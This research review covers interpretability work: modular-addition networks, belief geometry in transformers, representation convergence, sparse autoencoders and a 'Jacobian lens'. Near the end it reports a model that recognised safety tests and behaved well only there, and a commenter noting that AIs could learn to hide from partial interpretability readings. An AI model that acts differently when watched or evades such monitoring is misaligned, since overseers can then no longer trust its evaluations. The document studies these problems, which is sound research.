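An AI could still learn what people *call* harm. Laws, complaints and everyday conversations all contain evidence about it, so it might be a fairly natural latent across different people's judgements. But, like the guardrail's accident log, this latent would miss an injury that someone had hidden from everyone.

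Chan and colleagues write that it would take an "especially fortunate world" for human values themselves to be concepts that most AI systems learn. If AI systems shared only plainer concepts, designers could use those to define harm, for example by counting deaths and broken bones. A guardrail based on that definition would be easier to check, but it would allow fraud and blackmail.

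## Trained neural networks as a test of shared, readable concepts

The theorems about natural latents cover when two learners *must* share a concept, but finding out how often they do requires studying real learners. Trained neural networks are the best evidence available. Nobody chose the contents of their hypotheses, and researchers can measure and change every number inside them, and retrain the same design from a different random start. Researchers can therefore test whether people can read a learned hypothesis after training, and whether separate learners form the same concepts. Both questions are easiest to study on tasks simple enough that people will recognize the right answer when they find it.

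### A network that adds on a clock

*Modular addition* is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized these and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

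The researchers then worked out what it had learned. The network had arranged the 113 numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. It did this on five circles at once, each with its own *frequency* *k*, which is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Standard trigonometric identities turn the sines and cosines of the two inputs, *a* and *b*, into those of their sum. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score, which is roughly

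$$\sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The right answer scores 1 on every circle. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418 at the other four frequencies. If the circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with the formula's, the network's already tiny error fell to about a fifth of its previous size. Removing the five frequencies left the network no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The formula was therefore a short description of the learned hypothesis that predicted what the network would do on every possible input. The modular addition result shows that a simple learning rule can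 produce a hypothesis that people can read, although they still can't describe GPT-3, which also came from a simple learning rule, in this way.

### The same circle with a different calculation

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add on a 59-hour clock and argued that some of them learned a different method. Both methods start by putting the numbers on a circle. The method Nanda and colleagues described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, adds the two angles. The Pizza method averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and finds the answer from that point's direction. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling this gives 4.

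The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another. When the researchers left a Pizza network with one circle, its accuracy was only 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three still got every answer right.

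Both networks arranged the numbers in a circle. Someone who had seen only this might have concluded that the networks worked the same way, and would then have had no reason to expect one of them to struggle with 1 + 7.

In 2025, two papers argued that the networks have more in common than this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues described both methods as versions of one procedure that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, for example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and a few groups together leave only one. The researchers predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the size of the clock,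 and found this in networks of several designs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks. Its first layer of neurons contained the disc of averaged points that was supposed to identify a Pizza. The researchers think the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. However, a network that received the two numbers side by side rather than combined formed a doughnut shape instead of a disc.

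So more than two years later, researchers were still revising their account of the field's standard example of a fully understood network. Whether two networks have learned "the same algorithm" also depends on how abstract the description is. The remainder procedure describes all of these networks, but it is too general to show which sums will be hard for a particular network.

The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same kind of repeating features in a network with a very different design, which generates images of the answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) claimed that the trigonometric method extends to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list, but McCracken and colleagues report that another group found a different mechanism in networks trained under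 identical conditions.

Networks trained to multiply on a clock seemed less readable, because they appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to a method of analysis suited to addition. On a 7-hour clock, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, the second and third powers, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, they found that the network used only a few frequencies and multiplied by adding exponents.

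A hypothesis can therefore look opaque because people are analysing it in the wrong terms. Here the right terms came from number theory, but no one has a comparable theory of tires or friendship.

### A Bayesian posterior inside a transformer

Researchers can also compare a network with an ideal Bayesian learner. Suppose a hidden process is always in state A, B or C. It prints the letter of its current state 80% of the time and each of the other letters 10% of the time. After each letter, it has an 80% chance of staying in the same state and a 10% chance of moving to each of the others. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters would update like this:

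| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any letter | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After seeing "A" | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| After the process may have moved | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| After seeing "B" | 30% | 62% | 8% |

Each row is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Adam Shai and colleagues used a process of this kind in which the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), they trained a transformer to predict the next symbol and examined its *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A linear projection of those numbers reproduced the fractal. The training data did not include the hidden states, so the network had learned to keep something like a Bayesian posterior over them in order to predict well.

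This result is striking, but the researchers knew the hidden process, so they knew what picture to look for. A projection also shows only that the information is present in a convenient form, but *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains part of how the network computes it. The attention mechanism, which carries information between positions in the text, gives less weight to symbols the further back they are. This produces a different fractal in the middle of the network, and the later layers turn it into the right one.

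In 2026, Shai and colleagues reported that a transformer trained on data from several unconnected processes represents its beliefs about each one separately. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two processes that influence each other. A linear projection recovered both sets of beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Separate beliefs take up much less space than a single belief about every combination of states. Ten unconnected processes with three states each have 59,049 combined states, but 20 numbers are enough to record a separate belief about each process. Kehrenberg couldn't find a way to make compression divide a world model into parts. Training did so here, but the researchers had built the data out of separate parts.

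The match is much weaker in text that looks natural. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes documents with eight hidden states that affect the wording. The linear projection from the best layer of a network trained on these documents had an R² of 0.49 and identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. Researchers can't make this comparison for ordinary text, because nobody knows its hidden states or the ideal posterior.

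### Whether large networks agree about what is similar

For large networks, researchers usually compare one network with another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as AI models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence was that as vision models and language models get larger, their representations become more alike in which things they place close together, even though vision models learn from images and language models from text.

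The main measure compares each item's nearest neighbours in two models. For a set of captioned photographs, a vision model processes the photographs and a language model processes the captions. If a cat's three nearest neighbours are a dog, a fox and a sofa in the vision model, and a dog, a fox and a tiger in the language model, the overlap is two thirds. The score is the average overlap over all the items. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would score about 1%.

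*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenged the evidence. Scores can rise with model size even when the models have no more in common. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. A 30-layer model and a 40-layer model have 1,200 such pairs, so some will match well by chance. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings between items and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

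*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared in measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items, but remained in measures based on neighbours. As models grew larger, their representations became more alike in which items were close together, but not in how close those items were.

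Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that correcting the best score over many layers can remove a real trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. Others accept the similarity but dispute what it means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have similar structure but rejects the further claim about an underlying reality. Another explanation, which this evidence doesn't rule out, is that large models are similar because they learn from data that humans collected and described.

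Most of these tests also use still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely examined whether models that predict the effects of actions converge, though a safety guarantee based on a world model would depend on that convergence.

### Whether the same concepts recur

Two networks can agree perfectly on the distances between inputs without having the same concepts. Suppose one network records a gear's speed and temperature as two numbers, and another records their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The distance between any two gears is the same in both networks, so any measure based on these distances gives a perfect score. But the second network has no single number for temperature, only mixtures of temperature and speed. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) similarly distinguishes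 the hypothesis that networks share a representation that may be rotated or stretched from the hypothesis that they share a set of concepts, only a few of which are active at a time.

Large networks seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so many neurons respond to several unrelated things. To find individual concepts, researchers usually train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, on the first network's activity. It learns a long list of *features*, which are directions in that activity, and rebuilds each pattern of activity from only a few of them. People then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

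Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether training a sparse autoencoder twice produces the same list of features. They trained autoencoders on the same network and the same data, changing only the random starting values. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Results were similar for other models and layers. The features of TopK autoencoders, then the leading type, varied more between runs than those of an older type.

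One autoencoder might have a single feature for dogs where another has separate features for large and small dogs, and both could rebuild the network's activity equally well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features usefully divide up the activity but are not a complete list of those the model "truly" uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

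Paulo and Belrose's result comes from several autoencoders trained on one network, so it doesn't show that different networks lack shared concepts, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of this. Two networks with identical concepts could still produce different lists of features. The result does show that finding a feature for "diamond" with one autoencoder is weak evidence that the network uses that concept. A feature that turns up again when an autoencoder is trained from a new random start is a better candidate for a concept the network uses.

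Researchers can strengthen the evidence by changing a feature and observing how the network's behavior changes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for groups of features that form triangles representing beliefs, like those in Shai and colleagues' small transformers. A group can look like a triangle merely because its features divide up some other quantity between them. Only one group had evidence from both predictions and interventions that the network was representing beliefs, and the paper presents this result as preliminary.

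### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, is one of the most detailed recent attempts to read a large model. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, assigns a direction in the model's activity to each word in its vocabulary. To find that direction, they calculate how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the model's tendency to produce the word, now or later, and average this over 1,000 prompts. The lens can then rank the words that the model is disposed to produce at a particular moment, whether or not it ever produces them.

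Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "arithmetic" in the early layers, then "nine" and then "seven", none of which appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

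They also split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens can put into words and the rest. The part in words made up only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping that part for another concept's moved the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, while swapping the rest did so only 5% of the time. So the lens seems to find a small part of the activity that strongly affects the model's answers.

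Other behaviour depends on what the lens leaves out. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a test in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but kept writing in Spanish when asked to continue it. Someone relying on the lens would have predicted the answer correctly but wrongly expected the continuation to be in French.

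The part that the lens expresses in words accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The basic method covers only concepts that match a single entry in the vocabulary, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens also depends on human language for its labels, much as the learned programs for Crafter depended on names in the game's code. If an AI had a concept that no human word fits, the lens would presumably show loosely related words or nothing. Yudkowsky's complaint that a network's contents are probably alien is about concepts like these.

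Even so, the lens has already revealed things that matter for safety. When the model read fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection". In some safety tests, it showed that the model recognized the situation as fictional, and removing that recognition brought out hidden harmful behaviour. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his contribution to the commentary, he expects the lens to help suggest what auditors should investigate, but he also expects many false alarms and doesn't expect it to reliably flag everything important.

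### Whether to keep aiming for full understanding

People can explain a network trained on modular addition well enough to predict its output for every input. Nobody has anything close to this for a large language model, and researchers disagree about whether to keep trying. Nanda's team announced in late 2025 that it had stopped. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach", and that it will instead choose specific safety problems and measure whether its methods help.

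Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to understand the rest of the network to do this. The team was disappointed with sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

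*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, argues for continuing to pursue a full understanding of neural networks. It compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions that nobody had thought to check. It also argues that understanding why a safety method works should help people predict when it will fail on a new kind of AI. As evidence of progress, the essay notes that in 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in networks that it trains from scratch to have few connections.

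According to the essay, every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. One demanding test would be to replace a network's activity with what people's explanations predict and check whether the network still works as well.

A commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AIs inherit much of that detail, and no person could hold it all in mind. Taking one question at a time doesn't solve the problem, because being certain of an answer would require ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could change it. This is difficult in practice because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate.

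This is close to Byrnes's argument about the number of facts an AI needs, and it seems right about certainty. Nanda and colleagues could account for their whole network because it did only one thing. But partial methods may not be enough. Another commenter pointed out that developers who use a partial reading to correct an AI give it an incentive to hide things from that reading. The Jacobian lens would leave plenty of room for this because it can't express most of the activity. A more complete understanding might be harder to evade.
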